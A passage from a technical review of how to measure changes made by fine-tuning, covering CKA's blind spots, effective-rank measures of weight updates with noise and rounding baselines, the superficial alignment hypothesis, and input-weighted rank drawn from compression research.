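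Removing these dimensions also discards part of what the model does. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that extreme dimensions in the last layer serve to predict frequent words. If fine-tuning changed how strongly a model favours common words, a CKA score computed without those dimensions might not reflect that change. It is safer to report scores both with and without them.

### Changing CKA while behaviour stays the same

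The dominance of large directions also works in reverse, because a few inputs that move far enough can push the score close to zero. Davari and colleagues prove this for any centred set of activations. Leave a share ρ of the points in place and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the old and new sets approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √d

where m is the average of the points that stayed, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the points, and d is the participation ratio. The gap between the two groups becomes the new set's dominant direction, and the old set has little variance along it.

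A single outlier can make two otherwise identical sets of activations look unrelated under linear CKA. As one typical point among 10,000 moves farther away in one set, CKA approaches about 0.001 if the original activations have a participation ratio of 100. Moving all the other points by the same amount in the opposite direction has the same effect, because CKA ignores a shift of all the points together.

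The researchers tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images and moved some of them in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA between the old and new activations quickly fell to zero, although one linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image had the same effect, but only at a very large distance.

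They then changed the network itself, training a CIFAR-10 network further to keep its outputs close to the original ones while making the CKA scores between its layers match a chosen pattern. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Accuracy was 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all layers and 85.4% after they lowered it. They also made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

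In the network with raised similarities, the representations of some images from a single class had moved far away from all the others. This is the same mechanism as in the proof, although the optimisation did not explicitly specify it.

High CKA scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was relatively high, but the filters in those layers looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification.

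These experiments show what is possible when someone optimises for a particular score, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that the transformations they studied may never arise in many applications. They advise the most caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models. The outlier result is probably the most relevant to ordinary fine-tuning, and recomputing the score without the inputs that moved furthest is an easy way to check for this effect.

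### Identical activations, unrelated updates

CKA depends only on activations, whereas a weight update also depends on the errors that training is meant to correct. Sweeney (2026) proves in *The Geometry of Updates* that two tasks can have identical activations but produce perpendicular updates to the output head.

Suppose one task is to tell cats from dogs and the other is to tell cars from trucks. Both use the same network, with one output head for all four labels, and each task assigns zero probability to the other task's labels. The activations on a shared probe set are identical, so CKA is 1. The gradient for the head is the outer product of the error and the activation. The first task has errors only for "cat" and "dog", so it changes only those two rows of the head. The second task changes only the other two rows, so the two updates have no non-zero entry in common.

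The similarity of head updates therefore cannot be computed from CKA alone. Strictly, Sweeney's theorem is about the two tasks' Fisher matrices, which contain products of gradient entries, but in this example the gradients are also perpendicular.

Something similar happens in a language model when the prompts stay the same and only the words used as labels change. Sweeney used such tasks to test methods for choosing the best source of training data for a LoRA. A method that looked only at activations chose correctly 20% of the time, no better than chance. Sweeney's method, which also uses the errors, chose correctly 66.7% of the time.

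The proof covers only the output head, and Sweeney does not argue that CKA is uninformative in general. Across pairs of tasks on a vision transformer, the correlation between CKA and the similarity of head gradients was 0.43. If fine-tuning changes only the output head, CKA is 1 at every layer before it, whatever the model has learned.

### CKA as a change detector

CKA works well for matching layers between separately trained networks, the task for which Kornblith and colleagues proposed it. They trained ten image networks with the same design from different random starting weights, then looked for the layer in one network most similar to each layer in another. With linear CKA, the most similar layer was the corresponding one 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several measures based on canonical correlation. Comparing separately trained networks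 requires a measure that is invariant to rotation, as CKA is.

In fine-tuned language models, CKA is typically near 1 in the early layers and falls towards the output. Phang and colleagues found this pattern in RoBERTa and ALBERT across most of their twelve tasks, using the vector of a special token that feeds the classifier. Within each fine-tuned model, the later layers also resembled one another, which suggested that the last few contributed little.

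They tested that idea by connecting the classifier directly to an earlier layer, with no further training. RoBERTa scored 95.5 on Yelp reviews without its top four layers and 96.1 with them. CKA alone did not guarantee this result, because two layers can have a CKA of 1 and still differ by a rotation that the classifier cannot handle.

The later layers of the third model, ELECTRA, were mostly dissimilar to one another, and removing almost any number of them made performance extremely poor. CKA thus correctly indicated which models had dispensable last layers.

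The researchers also trained new classifiers on the original models' intermediate layers. These did much worse than classifiers on the fine-tuned layers, so the changes inside the models mattered for the tasks.

A low CKA score is more informative about change than a high one. Rotation, uniform scaling and constant shifts do not lower the score, so a low score means that the arrangement of the inputs has changed in some other way. If the score stays low after the most extreme inputs and dimensions are removed, a few outliers are not the cause. Recomputing the score with the inputs the layer received before fine-tuning shows how much of the change comes from the layer's own weights. A high score rules out much less, and a residual norm can reveal changes that CKA misses.

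CKA can also give some indication beforehand of where fine-tuning will matter. Liu and colleagues measured how similar each layer of a model was to its neighbours, then fine-tuned the model and put the original weights back into a few consecutive layers at a time. Restoring the layers that had been least like their neighbours raised the loss most. Across five chat and instruction models and five datasets, the rank correlation between similarity and loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. When they trained only some layers, choosing those with low similarity also reduced the loss more than choosing others.

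This does not work for every model. In the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, the correlation ranged only from −0.31 to 0.15. Depth may also explain some of the stronger correlations. In the chat version, the representations changed most between layers 8 and 14 and very little after layer 15, so any quantity larger in the first half of the network would show a similar correlation.

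## The effective rank of the update

Researchers use the rank of the weight update ΔW, which can be computed without input data, to judge whether fine-tuning concentrated its changes in a few directions or spread them across many. The strict rank is little help because full fine-tuning nearly always changes the weights at least slightly in every direction. Measures of effective rank discount the weak directions, but different measures can give very different values for the same matrix.

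### Five ways to count directions

Let ΔW have singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, where d is the smaller of its two dimensions. The share of the update's energy, or squared Frobenius norm, in direction i is pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ². The table defines five common measures and applies each to a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
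| Threshold count | Number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest | 1,000 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σqᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 986 |
| 90% energy rank | Smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy | 891 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σpᵢ² | 110 |
| Stable rank | ‖ΔW‖_F²/σ₁², which equals 1/p₁ | 11 |

If all 1,000 singular values were equal, the 90% energy rank would be 900 and the other four measures would be 1,000. Making one singular value ten times larger hardly affects the measures that count directions, since it is still one direction among 1,000. But that direction now holds 9% of the energy, and stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, so it falls from 1,000 to about 11.

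Three of the measures are related through the Rényi rank, (Σpᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)). It equals the number of non-zero directions when α = 0, the participation ratio when α = 2, and the stable rank as α goes to infinity. The threshold count is a practical version of the α = 0 case. The Rényi rank never increases as α rises, so the stable rank is at most the participation ratio for any matrix, whether or not it comes from fine-tuning.

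Researchers use these names inconsistently. Some compute the entropy from the squared singular values, which gives 723 in the example instead of 986. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) does this and calls the result the participation ratio, a name that usually refers to the quantity that equals 110 here.

All five measures ignore the size of the update. Multiplying ΔW by 100 changes none of them.

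### Null-space drift and the rank

The toy layer's four updates show what these measures miss. Updates C and D, for instance, differ only by null-space drift.

| Update | Non-zero singular values | Threshold count | Entropy effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1.41, 1.41 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
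| D | 3, 3, 1 | 3 | 2.73 | 2 | 2.21 | 2.11 |

The stable rank of D is (9 + 9 + 1)/9 = 2.11. Its normalised singular values are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, whose entropy is 1.004, so the entropy effective rank is e^1.004 = 2.73. The drift has more than doubled both measures without changing any output on the probe set.

Updates A and B have the same rank by every measure, yet A changes no outputs and B changes all of them. If the drift in D were 3,000 instead of 3, the threshold count would fall to 2, because the only direction that affects the outputs would be below the threshold.

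Drift can also lower the rank. Suppose B also added 3 to the third diagonal entry, which acts on an unused input. The singular values would be 3, 1.41 and 1.41, and the stable rank would fall from 2 to 13/9, or about 1.44. Avoiding these errors requires weighting the update by the layer's inputs.

### The noise baseline

A rank is hard to interpret on its own, even without drift. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares each measure with its value for a random matrix of the same shape.

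For stable rank, a short formula gives the baseline. If the entries of an m × n matrix are independent with variance 1, its squared Frobenius norm is about mn, and its largest singular value is about √m + √n. The stable rank is therefore about

mn/(√m + √n)²

A random n × n matrix has a stable rank of about n/4, which is 1,024 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. A random matrix with the shape of an MLP matrix in Qwen2.5-0.5B (896 × 4,864) has a stable rank of about 439, or 49% of the maximum. A stable rank at 25% of the maximum is therefore the same as that of noise in a square matrix, but about half that of noise in this MLP matrix.

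LoRA is based partly on the idea that fine-tuning needs only low-rank updates. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) examined the updates from full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. After only 0.25 billion tokens, the 90% energy rank was 10 to 100 times the rank typically used for LoRA, and it grew with further training. The rank was higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle layers.

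The researchers suggested that this might explain why LoRA learned less from the same data. On HumanEval, a programming test, LoRA with rank 256 peaked at 22.4%, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning.

Biderman and colleagues also examined one query projection in detail. Capturing 90% of the energy took about 2,000 of 4,096 directions for both the original and the fine-tuned weights, and the update had a similar spectrum. A random matrix of this shape would take about 2,090, so by this measure the update was nearly indistinguishable from noise. They noticed the resemblance too, having found that adding faint random noise to a weight matrix also produced similar spectra.

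The paper notes that full fine-tuning may find a high-rank update even when a low-rank one would work as well. Its spectral analysis covered only continued pretraining, which trains on large amounts of plain text or code. On a dataset of programming questions and answers, LoRA with rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, scoring 49.8% against 49.7%.

### Nearly full rank, yet concentrated

Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on several kinds of data and measured the effective rank of the update to all 168 attention and MLP matrices. The table gives the averages as percentages of the maximum rank.

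| Matrix | Threshold count | Entropy effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 43.6 |
| Original weights | 97.6 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 53.7 | 17.8 |
| Update from instructions | 97.3 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 38.1 | 9.7 |
| Update from Wikipedia | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 36.5 | 9.3 |
| Update from Python code | 97.5 | 81.7 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 9.4 |
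| Update from scrambled text | 94.1 | 74.5 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Update from DPO | 96.6 | 81.0 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 5.3 |
| Update from DPO, half the labels swapped | 96.7 | 81.1 | 53.7 | 30.4 | 5.5 |

The update from instruction data is at 97% of full rank by the threshold count, only 2% below noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The two results are compatible because the strongest direction holds on average 4.2% of the update's energy, compared with 0.6% for noise, while most of the energy is spread over a long tail of weaker directions. Altaf first used the threshold count and concluded that fine-tuning looked almost like noise.

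The threshold is arbitrary. Counting only singular values above 10% of the largest gives 79% for the instruction update and 96% for noise. Without the strongest direction, the stable rank is 12.6% for the update and 44.0% for noise, so the concentration does not come from a single outlier.

The averages hide large differences between matrices. The instruction update has a stable rank of 3.2% in the query projections, compared with 25% for noise, and 25.1% in the value projections, compared with 54% for noise.

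A stable rank below noise does not show that the model learned anything in particular during fine-tuning. The original weights also have a stable rank well below noise, as does the difference between two unrelated models. Altaf discovered the latter by accident, when the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B turned out not to descend from the main released version of the base model. The cosine between their weights was 0.00, but their difference still had a stable rank 4.4 times below noise, almost the same as that of the true update. Altaf traced the instruction-tuned model to a different base checkpoint, and the cosine between their weights was 0.995. Checking the cosine before computing an update is an easy way to avoid using the wrong base model.

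### What the training data changes

Altaf tested whether instruction data has a distinctive effect on the update by training Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on equal numbers of tokens of instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code. On Qwen, the stable ranks differed by less than half a percentage point. On SmolLM2, they were 2.5% for instructions, 2.0% for Wikipedia and 3.4% for code, and repeating the runs with new data samples changed them by at most 0.03 points. The data therefore affects the spectrum, but the value for instructions lies between those for ordinary text and code.

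The code runs took fewer training steps because Python files are long. Matching the number of steps raised the stable rank for code to 11.4% on Qwen and 4.2% on SmolLM2. The difference in steps therefore does not explain why code gives a less concentrated update on SmolLM2.

Training on Wikipedia articles with the words of each article shuffled produced the most concentrated updates. Their stable rank was 4.2% on Qwen and 0.9% on SmolLM2, where a single direction held 21% of the energy. This text contains little to learn beyond word frequencies, so Altaf tested whether the strongest directions of these updates simply pushed the model towards frequent words. They did in the later layers, but so did the strongest directions from training on instructions and code, and the concentration remains unexplained.

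As a further control, Altaf ran DPO on the instruction-tuned Qwen model with 10,000 pairs of better and worse answers, then repeated the run with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. The first model preferred the better answer in 65% of new pairs and the second in 51%, so the second had learned essentially no preference. Yet the two updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank, 5.3% and 5.5%.

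The updates did differ in direction. Two DPO runs with correct labels but different samples had updates with an average cosine of 0.084, which is far above chance for matrices with more than 100,000 entries each. The cosine between the second of these runs and the swapped control was only 0.001, as one would expect if the correctly labelled half of the control's data pushed the weights one way and the swapped half pushed them back. The first run, which used the same pairs as the control, had a cosine of 0.040 with it. There was only one control run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the updates clearly differed in a way that was not visible in the spectrum.

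### Rounding

Rounding can distort an update's rank as well as its size. Suppose training produces a rank-one update with rows (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), in units of the rounding step, and the original weights lie exactly on the rounding grid. After rounding, the update's rows become (1, 1) and (1, 0), and its rank is 2.

In the 16-bit version of the model from *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, the median weight change from LoRA was 1.5% of a rounding step, and only 2.6% of the weights changed after rounding. The stored change had 34% of the norm of the learned update, and its cosine with that update was 0.24 to 0.28, depending on the type of layer. Merging the same update into a version with 8-bit and 4-bit weights left 7% of the norm. The paper's training method allows for this by computing the loss on the rounded weights, but the rank of the stored change would still be a poor guide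 to LoRA's low-rank update.

Altaf estimates how much of an update could have come from rounding alone. The method simulates the rounding error in both checkpoints, finds the largest singular value of that error, and counts how many of the update's singular values exceed this "rounding floor", because rounding cannot create a stronger direction.

Altaf applied the five rank measures to 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. The threshold count was between 91% and 99% for every pair, while stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times below noise. In nine pairs, at least 91% of the directions were above the rounding floor. Three others had much smaller shares:

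| Update | Directions above the rounding floor | Weights with no stored change | Threshold count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 78% | 14% | 97% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO stage | 13% | 39% | 91% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning stage | 3% | 52% | 92% |

The remaining pair, OLMo 2 1B's supervised stage, has a base checkpoint in 32-bit format, and Altaf did not compute its floor.

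In the two later OLMo stages, rounding could account for most of the directions in the threshold count. Rounding affects stable rank less because it mainly adds many tiny singular values. Altaf's first runs stored their weights in 16 bits, and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. The runs reported above kept the weights in 32 bits, and almost every weight changed.

### Does an unchanged rank make post-training superficial?

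Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, a language model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later alignment training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If this is right, post-training might change the weights only slightly.

In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy effective rank of each full weight matrix W in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, and found the values nearly identical. In one key projection of Qwen3-14B, it was 935 both times. The effective rank averaged about 85% of the maximum.

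They reasoned that effective rank measures how many dimensions a matrix really uses. They argued that if this number stays the same, post-training has largely preserved the matrix's singular subspaces and mostly applied linear transformations among them, so the knowledge from pretraining is still there. They added this to existing evidence for the same view. For instance, post-trained models solve more problems on the first attempt than their base models, but often solve fewer when both get many attempts. This suggests that post-training makes a model favour some of the solutions it could already find.

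The inference about subspaces is the weak step, because effective rank depends only on singular values. In the toy layer, for example, all four singular values of W are 1 before and after update B, so the effective rank stays at 4 even though every output changes.

Altaf tested the claim on real models. Post-training changed the effective rank of W by only 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06% in Qwen3-8B, which confirms the measurement. But across seven pairs of base and instruct models, random updates of the same size as the real ones also changed it by at most 0.5%. The real updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times less, so they have some structure, but this is visible only when they are compared with random updates.

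Altaf then checked what a random update does to a model's ability to solve GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% | – |
| Base model with a random update, two draws | 4.1% and 4.8% | 0.50% |
| Base model with the real update's singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruct model, which contains the real update | 64.5% | 0.13% |

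The effective rank thus changed by half a per cent while the model lost almost all its ability on this test. Many of the damaged models' answers reached the length limit, but only 7–8% of the finished ones were correct, compared with 63% for the base model. The update in the third row has exactly the same singular values as the real one, and therefore the same rank by every measure, so its directions must have made it destructive.

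Although the real update disrupted the model less in some respects, it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.1 to 50.1, while the random updates raised it to 33.1. The real update changed the model's predictions a great deal, but in ways that suited a chat assistant.

This experiment covers one model and one task, which is enough to show that effective rank can stay unchanged despite severe damage. Effective rank is therefore not enough to determine whether post-training is deep, and, as Altaf says, the experiment does not show that it is.

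Qi and colleagues also found that post-training barely changes the singular values of W, across 12 series of models. The cosine similarity between the singular values before and after post-training was always above 0.9999. They then removed the part of each update that directly rescales the original singular values. In 24 of 25 cases where post-training had improved mathematics scores by at least one point, the model stayed within 4.3 points of its score with the full update. The exception, a small model trained to imitate a much larger one, lost 20.3 points.

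They partly agree with Wu and colleagues that post-training mainly reorganises what pretraining built. But they think the useful change is in how a layer connects input directions to output directions, which the effective rank of W cannot detect. Whether this reorganisation is superficial depends on how the term is defined.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis precise by measuring how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score on a task, expressed as the length of a program in bits. Pretraining made strong performance possible, and post-training greatly reduced the information needed to reach it. For post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or little more than a kilobyte, brought almost no further gain.

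Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in following instructions. This supports the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach, but the models' post-training data included training examples for both tests, which could explain part of the improvement.

### Editing an update by its effective rank

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models. Their method, Timber, computes the entropy effective rank of ΔW, keeps that many of its strongest directions, and shrinks the others. This is meant to move the model partway back to its base version and recover some of the variety in its answers. Average scores over five benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points across seven models.

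Some of this may be chance. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers also tried removing the weakest 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the directions. The average was 74.1 without any edit and 74.8 with Timber. The removals gave 74.3, 74.5, 73.8 and 74.6, with no clear trend.

Altaf points out that the entropy effective rank of an update is close to its noise value, so Timber's cutoff is very high. On Qwen3-0.6B, Timber keeps 83% of the directions at full strength, and these hold 98.9% of the energy. On GSM8K, the recommended version left accuracy at 62.3%. Shrinking the whole update to about three-quarters of its size raised accuracy to 65.8%, which was also better than a cutoff based on stable rank.

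The two studies conflict on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions. Wu and colleagues reported a rise from 23.7% to 28.8% for Qwen3-0.6B. Altaf found 25.9% without the edit and 26.4% to 26.9% with it, with an uncertainty of about three points either way. Altaf used different prompts and length limits, so this was not an exact replication, and a small gain remains possible.

Shrinking the update uniformly does not reliably improve results either. On GPQA-Diamond it appeared to lower accuracy by about three points, and Wu and colleagues found that shrinking the update by much more than 5% quickly harmed Llama 3.2 1B.

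### A poor guide to LoRA rank and accuracy

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) tested whether the effective rank of a full update indicates what rank LoRA needs. They trained a small transformer on artificial facts, edited facts by full fine-tuning, and counted the directions needed to capture 95% of each update. They then made the same edits with LoRA.

Changing one fact by full fine-tuning produced an update with an effective rank below 40 out of 256, and LoRA with rank 32 could make the same change. Making the same change to ten facts gave the full update a much higher rank, but LoRA with rank 32 still succeeded. LoRA needed a rank of at least 64 only when the ten facts needed ten different changes. The full update's rank also depended on which layers were free to change. For the larger edits, fine-tuning fewer blocks lowered this rank, in some cases by a factor of ten, and the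 edits could still succeed. The researchers concluded that the rank of the full update does not help in choosing the rank for LoRA.

LoRA updates often use much less than their permitted rank. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained RoBERTa models on three language tasks with permitted ranks from 1 to the full layer width. The stable rank of the updates stayed within a narrow range even as the permitted rank increased.

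The effective rank of the update also changes during training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, followed a DPO run from start to finish and found that the entropy effective rank fell early, partly recovered and then levelled off. In all 12 combinations of model, training method and data that they examined, LoRA updates developed a few strong directions and a persistent tail of weaker ones.

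Effective rank does not reliably predict accuracy either. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3 8B on hard mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. They measured effective rank from the entropy of the squared singular values and averaged it over layers.

| Permitted LoRA rank | Batch size | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 4.7 | 78.1% |
| 64 | 64 | 13.8 | 73.1% |
| 256 | 64 | 18.0 | 2.3% |
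| 8 | 128 | 4.2 | 64.0% |
| 64 | 128 | 10.3 | 8.7% |

At the smaller batch size, the failed run had the highest effective rank of the three, but a high effective rank does not imply failure. Two other methods, DoRA and QuanTA, produced updates with much higher effective ranks than any of these LoRA runs, and averaged 74.4% and 75.1% over three runs each. Full fine-tuning had a lower effective rank than either method and averaged 73.2%. The spread between runs was 8 to 11 points, so these three averages are practically the same.

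The collapse at high rank may depend on the training settings. Kazakov and Javat set LoRA's scaling constant γ to 32 divided by the rank, or 0.125 at rank 256. Biderman and colleagues had found that a constant of 2 worked much better at that rank, although they used supervised training. Kazakov and Javat also note that Thinking Machines trained the same base model with LoRA at rank 128 and saw no collapse.

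## Rank after weighting the update by the layer's inputs

Scaling each input direction of ΔW by how much the inputs use it keeps null-space drift out of the rank.

### The input-weighted update

The input-weighted update is

M = ΔW·S^(1/2)

where S = XXᵀ/N is the second-moment matrix of the layer's N inputs. Its square root S^(1/2) has the same eigenvectors, with the square roots of the eigenvalues. If the inputs have an average squared component of 4 along an eigenvector, the weighting doubles what ΔW does there. If they have none, it multiplies by zero.

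The squared Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F² is the average squared length of the output change ΔWx, by the trace identity for the squared residual. Its square root, ‖M‖_F, is therefore the fixed-input residual before division by the size of the old output.

The squared singular values of M split this total by output direction. Because MMᵀ = (ΔW·X)(ΔW·X)ᵀ/N, M has the same output directions as the matrix of output changes, ΔW·X, and its singular values are those of ΔW·X divided by √N. If a singular value σ has output direction u, the average squared change along u is σ². The effective rank of M therefore estimates how many output directions the change is spread across.

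Weighting can raise the effective rank, but never the exact rank. Suppose ΔW has singular values 3 and 1, the two matching input directions are eigenvectors of S, and the average squared inputs along them are 1 and 9. Both singular values of M are then 3, so the stable rank rises from 1.11 to 2.

In the four-input toy layer, S is diagonal with entries 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the entries of S^(1/2) are 1.41, 0.71, 0 and 0. Update D is also diagonal, with entries 0, −1, 3 and 3. Their product has a single non-zero entry, −0.71. D therefore has rank 3 before weighting and rank 1 after, even if the drift is 3,000 instead of 3.

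| Update | Singular values of ΔW | Singular values of M | Stable rank of ΔW | Stable rank of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | none | 2 | undefined |
| B | 1.41, 1.41 | 2, 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| C | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3, 3, 1 | 0.71 | 2.11 | 1 |

C and D, which have the same effect on the probe set, now have the same rank. For A, M is zero, so its stable rank is undefined (zero divided by zero) and only the norm shows that nothing changed.

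### Computing it

1. Run the original model on the probe set and average xxᵀ over the vectors x that enter the layer. This gives S.
2. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of S, set any eigenvalue that rounding has made negative to zero, and take square roots to form S^(1/2).
3. Multiply ΔW by S^(1/2) and compute the singular values of the product.
4. Apply the rank measures to them, and report the residual as well, since rank ignores size.
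5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random matrices of the same shape in place of ΔW.

If fine-tuning also changed the layer's bias, you can append a 1 to every input and add the bias change to ΔW as an extra column. Layers that receive the same input can share one S. *Dynamic Context-oriented Decomposition for Task-aware Low-rank Adaptation* (2025) points out that the query, key and value projections all receive the same input. The gate and up-projections of an MLP also share an input.

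Any matrix L with LLᵀ = S gives the same singular values as the square root. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the triangular Cholesky factor, but the standard algorithm for computing it fails if S has an exact null space. *Swift-SVD* (2026) avoids the square root by decomposing a layer's outputs directly. Here that would mean decomposing ΔW·X and dividing its singular values by √N.

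Model compression methods have to undo the weighting at the end, so they often add a small number to the diagonal of S to make it invertible. Measuring rank doesn't require an inverse, and the addition would bring back null-space drift. With 0.05 added to the diagonal of the toy layer's S, the weighted D has singular values of 0.74, 0.67 and 0.67 and a stable rank of 2.64, which is higher than without weighting.

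In real models, the drift may shrink rather than vanish. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2024) found in *QERA* that S^(1/2) was invertible for every pretrained model and dataset they tested, so the inputs had some component in every direction. The number of non-zero singular values would then be the same before and after weighting, but measures that depend on their sizes could change a great deal.

### Why the random update needs the same weighting

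When a layer's inputs vary mostly in a few directions, almost any update looks low-rank after weighting. *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025) notes that activations have low-rank structure even where a layer's weights may not.

A random matrix acts about equally on all input directions, so after weighting, its stable rank is at most about tr(S)/λ₁, the total energy of the inputs divided by the energy of their strongest direction. In the earlier example of a layer with 4,096 inputs, where the energy of the kth direction is proportional to 1/k², a random 4,096 × 4,096 update has a stable rank of about 1,024 before weighting and about 1.6 after it. A real update with a weighted stable rank of 2 would therefore be less concentrated than noise, even though 2 looks extremely low for a layer of this size.

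The toy layer has tr(S)/λ₁ = 2.5/2 = 1.25, which equals the weighted stable rank of update B. B affects both used coordinates equally, so the drop in its stable rank from 2 to 1.25 comes entirely from the inputs.

A second baseline keeps the singular values of ΔW but randomizes their directions, as Altaf did when testing how much damage a random update causes. If the real update has a lower weighted rank than this baseline, the difference must come from its directions, because the singular values are the same.

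Even that would not show that the model had learned anything, because gradients are larger along strong input directions whatever the errors are. In the 1/k² example, a single gradient step with random errors has a weighted stable rank of about 1.08, well below the 1.6 for noise. Distinguishing this effect from learning requires a control run on meaningless labels, like Altaf's DPO run with swapped preferences.

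No study seems to have compared the input-weighted rank of real fine-tuning updates with baselines like these. Most of the published evidence for the weighting comes from research on compression.

### Activation-aware decompositions

Researchers can compress a layer by replacing W with a low-rank matrix, which takes fewer numbers to store. Keeping the strongest terms of W's singular value decomposition gives the smallest possible error in the weights. *LatentLLM* (Koike-Akino, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the version that gives the smallest error in the outputs, which decomposes W·S^(1/2), keeps its strongest terms and then undoes the weighting.

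Wang and colleagues prove that each singular value of the weighted matrix equals the output error from dropping its term. When several terms are dropped, their squared errors add up. An earlier method, ASVD, scales each input coordinate separately by its average absolute size and lacks this property. In one example from Wang and colleagues, dropping a singular value of 0.1 under ASVD causes an error of 1.1, while dropping one of 0.9 causes an error of 0.7.

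*Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (Harder, Becking and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on LLaMA-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.68 on WikiText-2 before compression.

| Weighting | Perplexity with 80% of parameters | Perplexity with 60% of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain decomposition) | 19,438 | 52,839 |
| Each coordinate separately (ASVD) | 116 | 4,915 |
| Full second-moment matrix (SVD-LLM) | 7.87 | 13.81 |

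The ASVD figures depend heavily on the set-up, since Wang and colleagues obtained 11.14 with 80% of the parameters. But plain decomposition made the model unusable in both studies, so directions that look minor in the weights can be essential to the outputs.

Two other papers decompose a difference between weight matrices, which is closer to decomposing a fine-tuning update. Zhang and colleagues use a low-rank matrix to correct part of the error that quantization introduces, and they choose the matrix by decomposing the input-weighted error. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model quantized to 4 bits, average accuracy over six tasks was 2.97% higher than with ZeroQuant-V2, which decomposes the unweighted error.

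In *Delta Decompression for MoE-based LLMs Compression*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) compressed Mixtral-8×7B, in which each layer has eight alternative MLPs called experts, by storing one shared matrix plus a compressed difference for each expert. At 40% compression, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 6.22 when they decomposed the plain differences and 5.28 when they first weighted the differences by the inputs. The paper also reports the same sets of figures for a different experiment, which suggests a copying error, so this comparison is weak evidence.

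*CorDA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) multiplies W by XXᵀ instead of its square root, which exaggerates the strong input directions. For update B, this would give singular values in the ratio 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, and a stable rank of 1.06 instead of 1.25. CorDA is therefore unsuitable for counting directions of functional change, but it does find directions that matter for a particular ability.

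Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mathematics, training only the weakest components of each matrix and freezing the rest, then tested it on factual questions from NQ open. The model scored 14.99 before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it scored 4.21 when they had ranked the components without inputs, 7.20 when they had used text from WikiText-2 as inputs, and 9.36 when they had used questions from NQ open.

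### A large change along one direction

An update with a low weighted rank can still have a large effect. A rank-one update moves every output along the same line, but it can move them any distance.

Suppose a layer returns its two input coordinates unchanged, and fine-tuning adds five times the first input coordinate to the second output coordinate. For the probe inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the outputs become (1, 5.1) and (1, 4.9). The update has rank 1 both before and after weighting, yet the fixed-input residual is about 5. Linear CKA is 1 because both output vectors shifted by the same vector.

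Subtracting the average input before computing S would also hide this change. Koike-Akino and colleagues subtract it when a layer has a bias, which makes sense for compression because a new bias can restore the average output. For measuring an update, S should keep the average.

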